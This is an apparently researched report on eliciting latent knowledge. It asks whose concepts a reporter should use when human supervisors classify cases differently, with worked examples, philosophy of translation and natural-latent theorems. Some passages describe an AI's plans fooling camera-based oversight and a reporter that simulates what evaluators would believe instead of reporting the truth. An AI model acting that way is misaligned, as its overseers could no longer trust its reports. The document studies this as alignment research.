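# Whose concepts should a latent-knowledge reporter use when people classify the world differently?

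## What a latent-knowledge reporter is and what it translates

A latent-knowledge reporter is a component of an AI system that answers questions, in human terms, about what the rest of the system represents about the world. One is needed when a trained model holds information that its users lack and its ordinary output leaves out. Researchers call the task of training an honest reporter "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, or how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and presented a toy case and many attempted solutions. They believed none of the solutions would work in the worst case.

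### The SmartVault

The toy case is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. No human can operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI does it. The AI's central part is a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. A search procedure tries many sequences. People, or a model trained on their judgements, rate the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence whose footage looks best.

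People rate the footage, not the vault. Some sequence of actions may swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the footage will look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would catch a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also consider it a bad sign if the owner needs more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

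If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera, after a thief tampers with it, will still show a diamond, the tampering must have left some trace in the computation that produced the prediction. Their alternative is therefore to attach a second output, the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares that computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

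The evidence so far suggests that real models hold knowledge that their outputs leave out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which a language model's internal activity predicted whether a claim it had generated was true, even when the text was misleading. Decoders such as LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews, already put a model's internal activity into words.

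### Two networks and a map between them

Christiano and colleagues picture the inside of the predictor as a Bayes net in order to work out how a reporter might go wrong. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each node has probabilities for its possible values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these fix a probability for every combination of values. One node stands for the actions, two stand for the first and second parts of the video, and the rest stand for whatever the predictor uses in between, from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a diamond. To predict the second part of the video, the predictor sets the actions and the first part to their actual values and works out the probabilities of everything else.

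The human is also modeled as a Bayes net, with its own nodes. A person who labels training data sees the actions and both parts of the video, infers the probable state of each node in this net, and answers the question using the relevant nodes.

Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that succeeds however the predictor is built, so they reject any strategy that fails in even one coherent imaginary case. A predictor that runs on a Bayes net is such a case, although nobody supposes that trained networks or people literally work this way.

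Suppose the human net has a node for the location of the diamond, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. An honest reporter can translate between them with a simple loop. It goes through the positions until it finds one that contains the diamond, checks which of the human's options that position falls under, and sets the human node accordingly.

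Even this small function draws on two sources. Whoever writes it can get the diamond's coordinates from the predictor but has to take the vault's boundary from the human node, because a list of positions and their contents does not determine which positions count as "inside".

A direct translator is a reporter that applies the right function for each human node and then answers from those nodes as the human would.

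### Why the training data cannot separate the two reporters

The reporter could also fill in the human nodes by taking only the actions and the video from the predictor's net and running the human's own inference process on them. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the human simulator.

A little notation makes the difference plain. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the part of it that a human would get to see (the actions and both parts of the video), and *q* the question. Let *c* be the function that carries the predictor's state into the human nodes, *h* the inference by which a human gets from the video to those same nodes, and *A* the step from the nodes to an answer. Then

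- the direct translator computes *A*(*q*, *c*(*z*));
- the human simulator computes *A*(*q*, *h*(*v*)).

The training data can only come from cases in which people are confident of what happened, because nobody can reliably label the others. Christiano and colleagues propose letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. But if people judge these cases correctly, *h*(*v*) leads to the true answer in all of them, and so does *c*(*z*), provided the predictor represents the facts correctly. The following scenes show the answers to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

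| What happens | What the camera records | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries it off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber slowly raises a screen with a false picture, then steals it | The screen going up, then a diamond | No | No |
| The screen goes up between two frames | A diamond | No | Yes |

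Only the first three scenes can appear in the training data. The two reporters give the same answers on those scenes, so they have the same loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator, because it reproduces the mistakes while the direct translator answers correctly.

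Rewarding reporters whose answers vary between worlds that look the same on camera, as the direct translator's do in the first and last scenes, would not be enough to break the tie. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which cover a contest that drew 197 proposals, explain that a reporter can also vary its answers by treating the predictor's state as a random seed, without tracking anything real. The organisers found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, though some of the counterexamples needed further pessimistic assumptions about the predictor.

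*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved two theorems about this worry. It defines an honest answer as the value that the system considers most probable given what it observes, and it replaces the human with any evaluator that rewards answers according to its own best guess. The first theorem shows that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator. The second shows that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. For example, a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of them right, may have learned to recognise either correct code or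 code that the engineer would pass. The difference appears only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second theorem establishes only a risk, and it leaves room for methods that look inside the system and prefer one kind of reporter for its structure.

### When the two ontologies do not line up

Such methods run into the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues consider central. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, describes it as the problem of learning to map between "an AI's model of the world and a human's model". In this literature, an ontology is the set of things, kinds and properties that a person or model uses to represent the world. In the vault example, the human ontology contains diamonds and robbers, while the predictor's contains positions and their contents.

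Penalising complexity may favour the direct translator, but only if the predictor's ontology is close enough to the human's. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human inference, whereas the direct translator needs only the function *c*, whose size depends on how far apart the ontologies are. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that must say how many people are in a room, first from a predictor that represents the world as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then atoms, then fields. With each layer *c* may grow while the human simulator stays the same size, and at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. They do not expect a mismatch this tidy, and worry more about predictors whose internal workings match nothing a human would recognise as an abstraction.

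Another of their cases shows how much a correct answer depends on the human's concepts. The predictor represents influenza as the work of viruses, while its overseers believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only thing in the overseers' model that explains such a cluster. If the overseers ask whether there was miasma at the party, the intended answer is yes, because something real produced the pattern for which they use the word. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, the intended answer would be no. The authors would not rest an argument on this case, since the idea of miasma is too vague to give clear answers. They confine themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the human and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understood what had happened. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond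 for a fake falls within that limit, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not.

A suitable *c* may not always exist. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what these functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system and its developers share one set of variables, and they ask what an honest answer could be if the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that human and machine concepts overlap only in part and that even those that seem to be shared would turn out to differ on close inspection.

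Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a partial answer. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some set of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that her variable is a function of the second agent's, whatever variables the second agent uses. She can be sure if and only if two conditions hold. The observations must divide into parts that are independent of one another once the value of her variable is known, and each part alone must determine that value. Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated portions reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion carry no information about the other.

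If the human is the first agent and the predictor is the second, the theorem identifies human concepts that will be translatable. The guarantee covers only observations on which the two already agree, which is a serious restriction when the predictor forecasts much better than the human. A concept that fails the conditions may still be translatable from a particular predictor, but nobody can count on that in advance. Wentworth and Lorell mention the problem between humans from different cultures as well as between humans and AI.

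### Words, concepts and extensions

So far "the human nodes" have stood in for human concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, which people rely on to categorise, infer, remember and learn. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Most cognitive scientists take it to be a mental representation. Others take it to be an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from everything else and draw conclusions about them, or an abstract object, the meaning of a word. Whichever view is right, this report only needs to distinguish concepts from words. People who speak different languages can share a concept, and two speakers of one language may use the same word for different concepts.

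A concept's extension is the set of cases to which a person applies it. People also reason with concepts, so a concept is more than its extension, but the extension determines whether the answer to "Is this one?" is yes or no. A reporter's target concepts are the human concepts in which its answers are meant to be true.

Suppose two colleagues disagree about whether Tom is a bachelor, traditionally defined as an unmarried man. If one thinks Tom got married in the spring and the other thinks he didn't, they share a concept but disagree about the facts. This is a belief difference, and checking the marriage register will settle it. Now suppose they both know that Tom has never married and has lived with the same partner for fifteen years. One calls him a bachelor because he never married. The other doesn't, because to her a bachelor is a man without a partner. This is a concept difference,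 because they agree on the facts but classify Tom differently. A predictor with complete information about Tom could settle the first disagreement but not the second.

The same can happen at the vault. Suppose the diamond lies in the entrance hall, which a guard counts as part of the vault but an insurer does not. The predictor has the coordinates right, and neither person disputes them. The reporter still needs a boundary before it can say whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues have it take that boundary from "the human Bayes net", on the working assumption that all humans use the same one. If people use different ones, it is unclear whose the reporter should use.

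## What changes when supervisors do not share one set of concepts

Christiano and colleagues state the assumption of a single human Bayes net in a footnote. The assumption is part of a training strategy in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool another person who watches the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited any of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The operator should label this case because she knows she exploited number 9.

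According to the footnote, everyone in the example uses the same Bayes net. If people understand different things about the world, developers can generally do better by collecting labels from many people and having each label the cases they understand. "Human Bayes net" would then mean some informal combination of their models. Christiano and colleagues don't explain how to combine them, and they don't think it changes the basic picture.

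They are probably right about differences in knowledge. Once the observer hears about weakness number 9, he will accept the operator's label. A locksmith can label the cases that depend on locks and an electrician the cases that depend on wiring, and their labels will be consistent, because each would agree with the other if they knew the same things.

Differences in concepts remain even when people know the same facts. The guard and the insurer both know exactly where the diamond is, but they disagree about whether the entrance hall is part of the vault. Because both understand the case, the footnote's rule qualifies them both to label it, and they will give it opposite labels.

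### Two people and eight states

A partition of a set of cases is a division into groups that do not overlap and that together contain every case. A yes-or-no concept partitions cases into those where the answer is yes and those where it is no. When two people partition the same cases differently, there are two standard ways to combine their partitions:

- The common refinement is the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction either person draws. Two cases share a group only if both people put them together.
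- The common coarsening is the finest partition whose boundaries both people draw. Two cases share a group if either person puts them together, or if a chain of such pairings links them.

Suppose Alice and Bob both ask, "Is the diamond secure?" Alice runs the building and considers the diamond secure as long as it has not left the premises. Bob handles the insurance and considers it secure as long as someone the owner trusts is looking after it. The world can be in any of eight equally likely states. The two states in each row below differ only in whether the lights are on, which matters to neither Alice nor Bob.

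| States | Where the diamond is | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | On its pedestal, under guard | Yes | Yes |
| 3, 4 | In a thief's pocket, inside the building | Yes | No |
| 5, 6 | In a thief's pocket, outside the building | No | No |
| 7, 8 | With the owner's courier, outside the building | No | Yes |

Alice's and Bob's answers conflict in states 3, 4, 7 and 8, which is half of the eight states. Alice's answer carries no information about Bob's, because he says yes in two of the four states where she says yes and in two of the four where she says no.

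The common refinement of Alice's and Bob's partitions has four groups, which are the rows of the table. Anyone who knows the row can work out both answers. The common coarsening, which uses only boundaries they both draw, is a single group of eight, because their groupings connect every state to state 1. Alice puts state 1 with 2, 3 and 4. Bob puts it with 7 and 8, which Alice puts with 5 and 6. A reporter that used only the common coarsening would have to give the same answer whatever happened to the diamond.

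The refinement preserves both Alice's and Bob's distinctions, but it gives four possible answers to a question that each of them thinks has two. Whether they would want it depends on how people should pool their concepts, which is a separate problem from how a reporter learns those concepts.

### What the labels reward

Now let Alice and Bob each label a random half of the training data, and suppose that in every training case both of them know exactly what happened. A reporter that translates into Alice's concept agrees with all her labels. It contradicts Bob's in states 3, 4, 7 and 8, so it gets half of his labels wrong, or 25% of the total. A translator into Bob's concept does equally badly with Alice's. In general, if the two conflict in a fraction *d* of cases and Bob supplies a fraction *p* of the labels, then

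- a translator into Alice's concept contradicts *dp* of the labels;
- a translator into Bob's concept contradicts *d*(1 − *p*).

If Bob supplied only 40% of the labels, the figures would be 20% and 30%, and training would favour Alice's concept simply because she supplied more labels.

If Alice and Bob each supply half the labels, a reporter that ignores who is labelling will have an error rate of at least 25%. In each disputed state half the labels are "yes" and half are "no", so either answer contradicts half of them. There are sixteen ways to answer the four disputed states, all with the same error rate. One is Alice's concept and one is Bob's. Two others mean "secure in at least one sense" and "secure in both senses". The remaining twelve make the answer depend on whether the lights are on. On the usual measures of loss, a reporter that gives probabilities would do best by giving a probability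 of 50% in every disputed state. To a user, that would look like doubt about where the diamond is, even if the predictor represents its position exactly.

A reporter might work out who is labelling from how each person words questions, or from the kind of footage each tends to receive. It could then translate the predictor's state into that person's concept, or it could simulate what that person would believe after watching the footage. Alice and Bob know what happened in every training case, so both methods reproduce all their labels.

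The two methods give different results when the footage is misleading. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, pockets the diamond, and is still in the building when Alice and Bob ask whether the diamond is secure.

| Reporter | Training labels contradicted | Answer to Alice | Answer to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates into Alice's concept | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Translates into Bob's concept | 25% | No | No |
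| Translates into the asker's concept | 0% | Yes | No |
| Simulates the asker's beliefs | 0% | Yes | Yes |

Only the reporter that translates into the asker's concept gives both Alice and Bob answers that are true in their own terms. An honest translator into Alice's concept reports to Bob that the diamond is secure while a thief has it in his pocket. The simulator gives Bob the same answer, so he can't use it to tell the two reporters apart.

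Christiano and colleagues discuss a related problem in an appendix on data errors. They worry mainly that labellers' mistakes favour the human simulator, but they also point out that any arbitrariness in human answers has the same effect if developers train a model to predict those answers. They think there are many promising ways to deal with imperfect data. For instance, if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. Developers could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold judgement when they are unsure. Or they could search for the few labels that push the reporter towards simulation and recheck or discard them.

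All of this assumes that bad labels are rare and that the people who gave them would take them back. For a translator into Alice's concept, Bob's labels create an error rate of 25%, which is 2,500 times the 1 in 10,000 figure. Even if the two concepts conflicted in only 1% of cases, the rate would be 0.5%, or fifty times that figure. Bob has overlooked nothing, so a critic would have nothing to point out to him, and he will confirm his labels if developers recheck them.

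Disagreement of this kind favours any reporter that models the individual labeller. That includes a translator that adapts to the asker, which also fits every label, so disagreement alone doesn't favour simulation over translation. But a human simulator already needs such a model to work out what a person would believe, whereas a translator into a single shared concept doesn't. Disagreement therefore probably does give simulation some advantage, though how much depends on how complicated the concepts are. Developers could save the reporter some work by telling it who gave each label, but that would not help when Carol, who labelled nothing, asks whether the diamond is secure.

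### The reply from narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues' discussion of border cases suggests a reply, though they were not writing about disagreements between labellers. Narrow elicitation leaves out any question without an unambiguous answer, and they think it may be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. As long as the world is going well, it should be clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, so ambiguity about this means something has already gone wrong.

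One proposal is to train the reporter in a similarly forgiving way. Developers generate an alternative to the reporter's answer and have a person compare the two, rather than checking whether the reporter's answer matches the person's own. The reporter's answer gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. An honest answer should never be unambiguously worse, so the quirks of individual labellers no longer count against the direct translator.

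When people disagree about what the words in a question mean, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" judges answers by how things came about. Its example adapts the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its owners have replaced every plank. A man asks whether he is sitting on the same chair as a minute ago. The predictor represents the world as constantly changing fields and may have no variable for a lasting chair. The reporter should still say yes, because the man uses "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be unambiguously wrong to tell him that it is the same chair and that nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would still be wrong to tell him that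 nothing has happened to it.

The miasma case works the same way, since the intended answer depends on what actually made the guests ill. In another of their examples, an AI has to produce a strawberry on a plate. They concede that nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. But one can ask whether it came from a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. There is no ambiguity about that earlier plant.

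This would help Alice and Bob a good deal. They can disagree about what "secure" means and still agree on whether somebody took the diamond off its pedestal. A reporter that answers that question separates states 1 and 2 from the other six. If they also ask whether a thief has the diamond and whether it is still in the building, the answers distinguish every state in the common refinement, using only concepts they share.

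But the supervisors have to notice that they need to ask, and "Is the diamond secure?" is perfectly clear to each of them. In state 3, Alice and Bob would each have an unambiguous answer if they understood the situation, but their answers would be opposite. To exclude such questions, the definition of narrow elicitation would have to require that everyone who understood the situation would give the same answer, and checking this requires asking more than one person.

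The proposed loss has the same gap, because the outcome depends on who compares the answers. If Alice judges half the cases and Bob the other half, a translator into either concept again has a loss of 25%. If an answer instead counts as worse only when both find it unambiguously worse, translators into Alice's concept and into Bob's both have a loss of zero, and a reporter can't lower its loss by guessing who is judging. This is an improvement, but it requires both people to judge every case. It also gives the reporter no guidance in the half of the cases where they conflict, because all sixteen ways of answering have a loss of zero there, including the twelve that depend on the lights. Bob still interprets a "yes" according to his own concept, even if the reporter is using Alice's.

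How much this matters depends on what the reporter is for. Alice and Bob would presumably agree about a catastrophe, and Christiano and colleagues mostly care about catastrophes. But their claim that the important questions are not borderline is more convincing for "alive" than for "healthy" or "happy". Many deaf people do not consider deafness an illness and many doctors do, and they can disagree about it even when there is no catastrophe.

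The report's plan for the hard questions has a similar limit. It lets a person choose which future version of herself to trust based on simple facts, such as whether that version had enough to eat. The chosen version then chooses a further one, and so on. In another footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that the plan applies "almost verbatim" to an AI that represents a group, such as a firm or a neighbourhood. That may be so, but a group can follow the plan only if it already has a way to combine its members' conflicting answers into one.

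### Telling a difference in meaning from a difference in belief

So far Alice and Bob have known exactly what happened. In practice, supervisors may not, so developers who find that two labels conflict also have to find out why. Bob might label state 3 "not secure" because he mistakenly thinks the thief has already left the building, in which case somebody should correct him. But he might also give the same label because he uses the word "secure" differently, which is not a mistake.

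W. V. O. Quine doubted that people's behaviour could ever completely settle what their words refer to. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. The word might refer to any of these, and pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at one of them points at the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question either, because the linguist has to translate the word for "same", and he can always do so in a way that suits his guess about "gavagai". Quine concluded that linguists could write conflicting translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact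 would make one of them right.

Quine's rival translation manuals agree about when a speaker would say yes, so a reporter that followed the "wrong" one would still give the answers people expect. His argument is more of a problem for the theory, because it suggests that there may be no single correct function from the predictor's internal state to a person's concepts, even when only one person is involved.

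Donald Davidson's version comes closer to the labelling problem. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he describes two friends watching a ketch sail by. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses the word "yawl" a little differently from his companion.

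Davidson argued that the problem is general. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what he takes it to mean and on what he believes, and an interpreter who knows neither cannot work out one without assuming something about the other. His solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the speaker is right about most things and work out what his words mean on that basis. He did not think this would always give a unique result. When other people seem to think differently from us, he wrote, no principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts.

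Bob's answers all fit the hypothesis that he shares Alice's concept of "secure" but has strange beliefs. He would have to think that the diamond is outside the building in states 3 and 4 and inside it in states 7 and 8. We can test this by asking him where the diamond is. If he says in state 3 that it is inside the building, most people would conclude that he means something else by "secure". Someone could still defend the hypothesis by saying that Bob means something unusual by "inside", but they would then have to explain his answers about doors and walls too.

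Noam Chomsky, one of Quine's early critics, thought that translation was in the same position as any science. Evidence never proves a theory in physics either, and physicists do not conclude that there are no facts about physics. Quine answered that translation would remain indeterminate even if all the facts of physics were settled. Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), looked at how words combine. If "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", speakers should be willing to say "white gavagai" of a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they say it only of white rabbits, "rabbit" is the better translation. A defender of Quine can keep the other translation by giving "white" a more complicated meaning, but will soon need many more adjustments of this kind.

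For training a reporter, these replies seem good enough. To conclude that Bob has a different concept, developers need to ask him enough questions, in words he and Alice appear to share, to make the alternative far-fetched, but they don't need proof. A single yes-or-no label for each case is therefore too little, because developers can't use it to tell the two explanations apart.

David Lewis replied differently in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He thought that some properties are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things, and that an interpretation is better if it uses natural properties. "Rabbit" is a better interpretation than its gerrymandered rivals, even if the speaker's behaviour fits them all, because rabbits form a natural kind. If Lewis was right, the world partly determines what people mean, and it might also partly determine what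 a predictor represents.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar idea testable. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away from it. For example, people can predict a sled's speed without tracking each of its atoms. The second is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones. If all three claims were true without exception, people would hardly ever have different concepts of the same thing, and a capable predictor would already have their concepts.

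Commenters on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* object that people have different concepts even though their brains are nearly identical. They mention differences between languages, cultures, academic fields, and rival researchers within one field. Comparing cultures is the obvious way to test this. One commenter accepts the hypothesis that abstractions are useful but not the stronger one that they are unique, and thinks competing scientific schools suggest that a phenomenon can have more than one good theory. Another expects "tree" to be more natural than "justice", since ideas of justice probably depend on human social instincts and the accidents of evolution as well as on justice itself.

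Land ownership, which also comes up in the comments, shows how a concept can depend on what people want. American law traditionally gave landowners control over everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that landowners could not forbid planes to fly over. It changed because the old concept got in the way of something people valued, not because anyone had discovered something new about land. Two neighbours who had agreed about every earlier question of ownership could still have disagreed about whether the first plane to fly over was trespassing.

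Wentworth accepts that people's needs affect which abstractions they use. A tribe on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no two of them are arbitrarily close together. Some people may have a single concept of snow and others a dozen finer ones, but no two people will have intuitive notions of snow that differ only slightly. He thinks this is why a person can learn what someone else means by a word from only a few examples.

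If he is right, it would be much easier to find out what Alice and Bob mean. No natural abstraction of security would depend on whether the lights are on, so we could rule out the twelve arbitrary ways of answering, leaving four. Two labels from Bob, one in state 3 and one in state 7, would then show which of the four he uses. But Alice's and Bob's concepts are both among the four, and discreteness is no reason to prefer either.

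### Natural latents and the translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell give the idea a mathematical form. Like the philosophers, they begin with indeterminacy, citing a later paper by Quine for the point that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They also present evidence that concepts converge anyway. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain structures that people can recognise, and engineers have successfully merged parts of different networks.

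Their theorem about when one agent's hidden, or latent, variable is sure to be a function of another's rests on two conditions. For a pair of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent variable Λ, they are:

- Mediation: given Λ, the observations are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). If a die has an unknown bias, the bias mediates between two sets of rolls, because the first set is informative about the second only through what it reveals about the bias.
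- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it if any one patch reveals the colour.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The theorem assumes that each agent's variable mediates between the observations in that agent's own model. Under that assumption, the first agent is guaranteed a translation if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

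To prove this, suppose the first agent's variable is redundant, meaning that each observation alone determines it. The observations are independent given the second agent's variable, so that variable must contain any information they share. It therefore determines the first agent's variable. Conversely, the second agent could use *X*₁ as his hidden variable, since *X*₁ trivially mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and he could equally use *X*₂. For the first agent's variable to be a function of his in both cases, each observation alone must determine it, so it must be redundant.

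The conditions need only hold approximately. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually match, but they can differ if the bias is close to one half. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

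The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which is reasonable for Alice and Bob, who agree on the facts and differ only in their concepts. The theorem then implies that if both their concepts of security were natural latents over the same pair of observations, each would be a function of the other. But in the eight states, neither person's answer carries any information about the other's, so at most one of the concepts can be a natural latent over any given pair.

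Alice's and Bob's concepts could still be natural over different pairs of observations. Alice's might be natural over two scanners that each detect whether the diamond is in the building, and Bob's over two independent records of who has custody of it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

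The theorem may not apply to a person and a predictor even if their predictions are nearly equal. It still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but a difference in predictions that looks small can sometimes make it fail badly. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* describes this as the main remaining loophole. The agents could in principle settle any such difference by experiment, since they predict different results.

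A reader of the online version asked Wentworth and Lorell whether, if someone closed the loophole, even a superintelligence would need something close to human concepts in any domain where its predictions were not much better than ours. They agreed that it would, but said that the theorems aren't always robust in this way, though a related version is.

Redundancy is also a problem in the cases where people most want a reporter. Another reader noted that people often care about things that can't be determined from ordinary sensors. After a thief has put a false picture in front of the camera, no frame of the video determines where the diamond is. Its location is therefore not a natural latent over the frames. A predictor trained on the video might still represent the location in a form that someone can translate, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

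A newer theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation (2025), applies to whole systems of concepts instead of single variables. *Elementary Condensation* summarizes it roughly as the claim that any given data has a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on them.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates condensation with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two larger groups. A model of the points may have many hidden variables, such as the centre of each cluster and the centre of each group. To score the model on a subset of the points, one adds up the information in all the variables that contribute to that subset and compares the total with the information in those points. The score is perfect if the two are equal. If two models have perfect scores on every subset, each variable in one, together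 with the more general variables above it, is a function of the corresponding set of variables in the other. The theorem about two natural latents is a special case of this result.

This fits ordinary concepts better, since people use broad and narrow ones side by side. It also clarifies what convergence could do for Alice and Bob. Two ideal models of the vault might well both contain one variable for whether the diamond is in the building and another for whether a trusted person has it. Even if Alice and Bob accepted both variables, they would still disagree about which one to call "secure".

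## Sorting experiments with experts and novices

Alice and Bob are made up, and their concepts conflict about as badly as two concepts can. To find out how real people divide a domain, psychologists write each case on a card and ask someone to put the cards that belong together into piles, which gives a partition of the cases. If the person then merges the piles into larger ones and splits them into smaller ones, the result is a hierarchy. The distance between two cards is the number of steps up the hierarchy to a group that contains both. Researchers can average these distances across many people, or correlate one group's distances with another's to see how well the groups agree.

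Sorting avoids some of the problems of comparing people's words, since two people may make the same piles and name them differently. But a pile shows only the grouping a person chose that time. *Development of Conceptual Flexibility in Intuitive Biology* describes a set of 15 cards that combines five kinds of organism (mammals, birds, insects, trees and plants) with three habitats (forest, meadow and wetland). The beaver can go with the squirrel and the woodchuck, or with the loon, the dragonfly and the cattails. Someone who has to put each card in a single pile must give up one grouping to make the other, even if she has both concepts. Solomon, Medin and Lynch (1999) point out in *Concepts Do More Than Categorize* that sorting is only one of the things people do with concepts. Two people could make identical piles and draw quite different conclusions from them.

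### Physics problems

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices). Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. The experts made 8.4 piles on average and the novices 8.6. Both groups made almost the same piles when they sorted the problems a second time, so neither was sorting at random.

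The experts and novices put different problems together. Each group had eight people who sorted 24 problems, making 192 placements per group. The experts' three largest categories were Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), conservation of energy and conservation of momentum, which together covered 99 placements. The novices' largest category was angular motion, with 39 placements, followed by categories such as springs and inclined planes. Only five of the 20 category labels that Chi and colleagues list occurred in both groups. Seven of the eight novices paired two problems about a block on a slope. Six of the eight experts paired one of these with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both.

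In a second study, the researchers used 20 new problems and deliberately combined the same objects with different laws. Two of the problems describe a man who lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a block. In one, the solver must find the tension in the rope, and in the other, the man's speed when he lands. The two are otherwise identical. Four people sorted the 20 problems as follows.

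| Sorter | Tension problem | Speed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Student after one mechanics course | A block hanging down | A block hanging down |
| Fourth-year physics student | Forces, with a massless pulley | Forces, with a massless pulley |
| Graduate student | Statics, or balancing forces | Conservation of energy |
| Professor | Newton's second law | Conservation of energy |

The beginner sorted the 20 problems into nine piles and the professor sorted them into six. The common refinement of the two sortings has 17 groups, nearly one for each problem, and their common coarsening is a single group, as it was for Alice and Bob.

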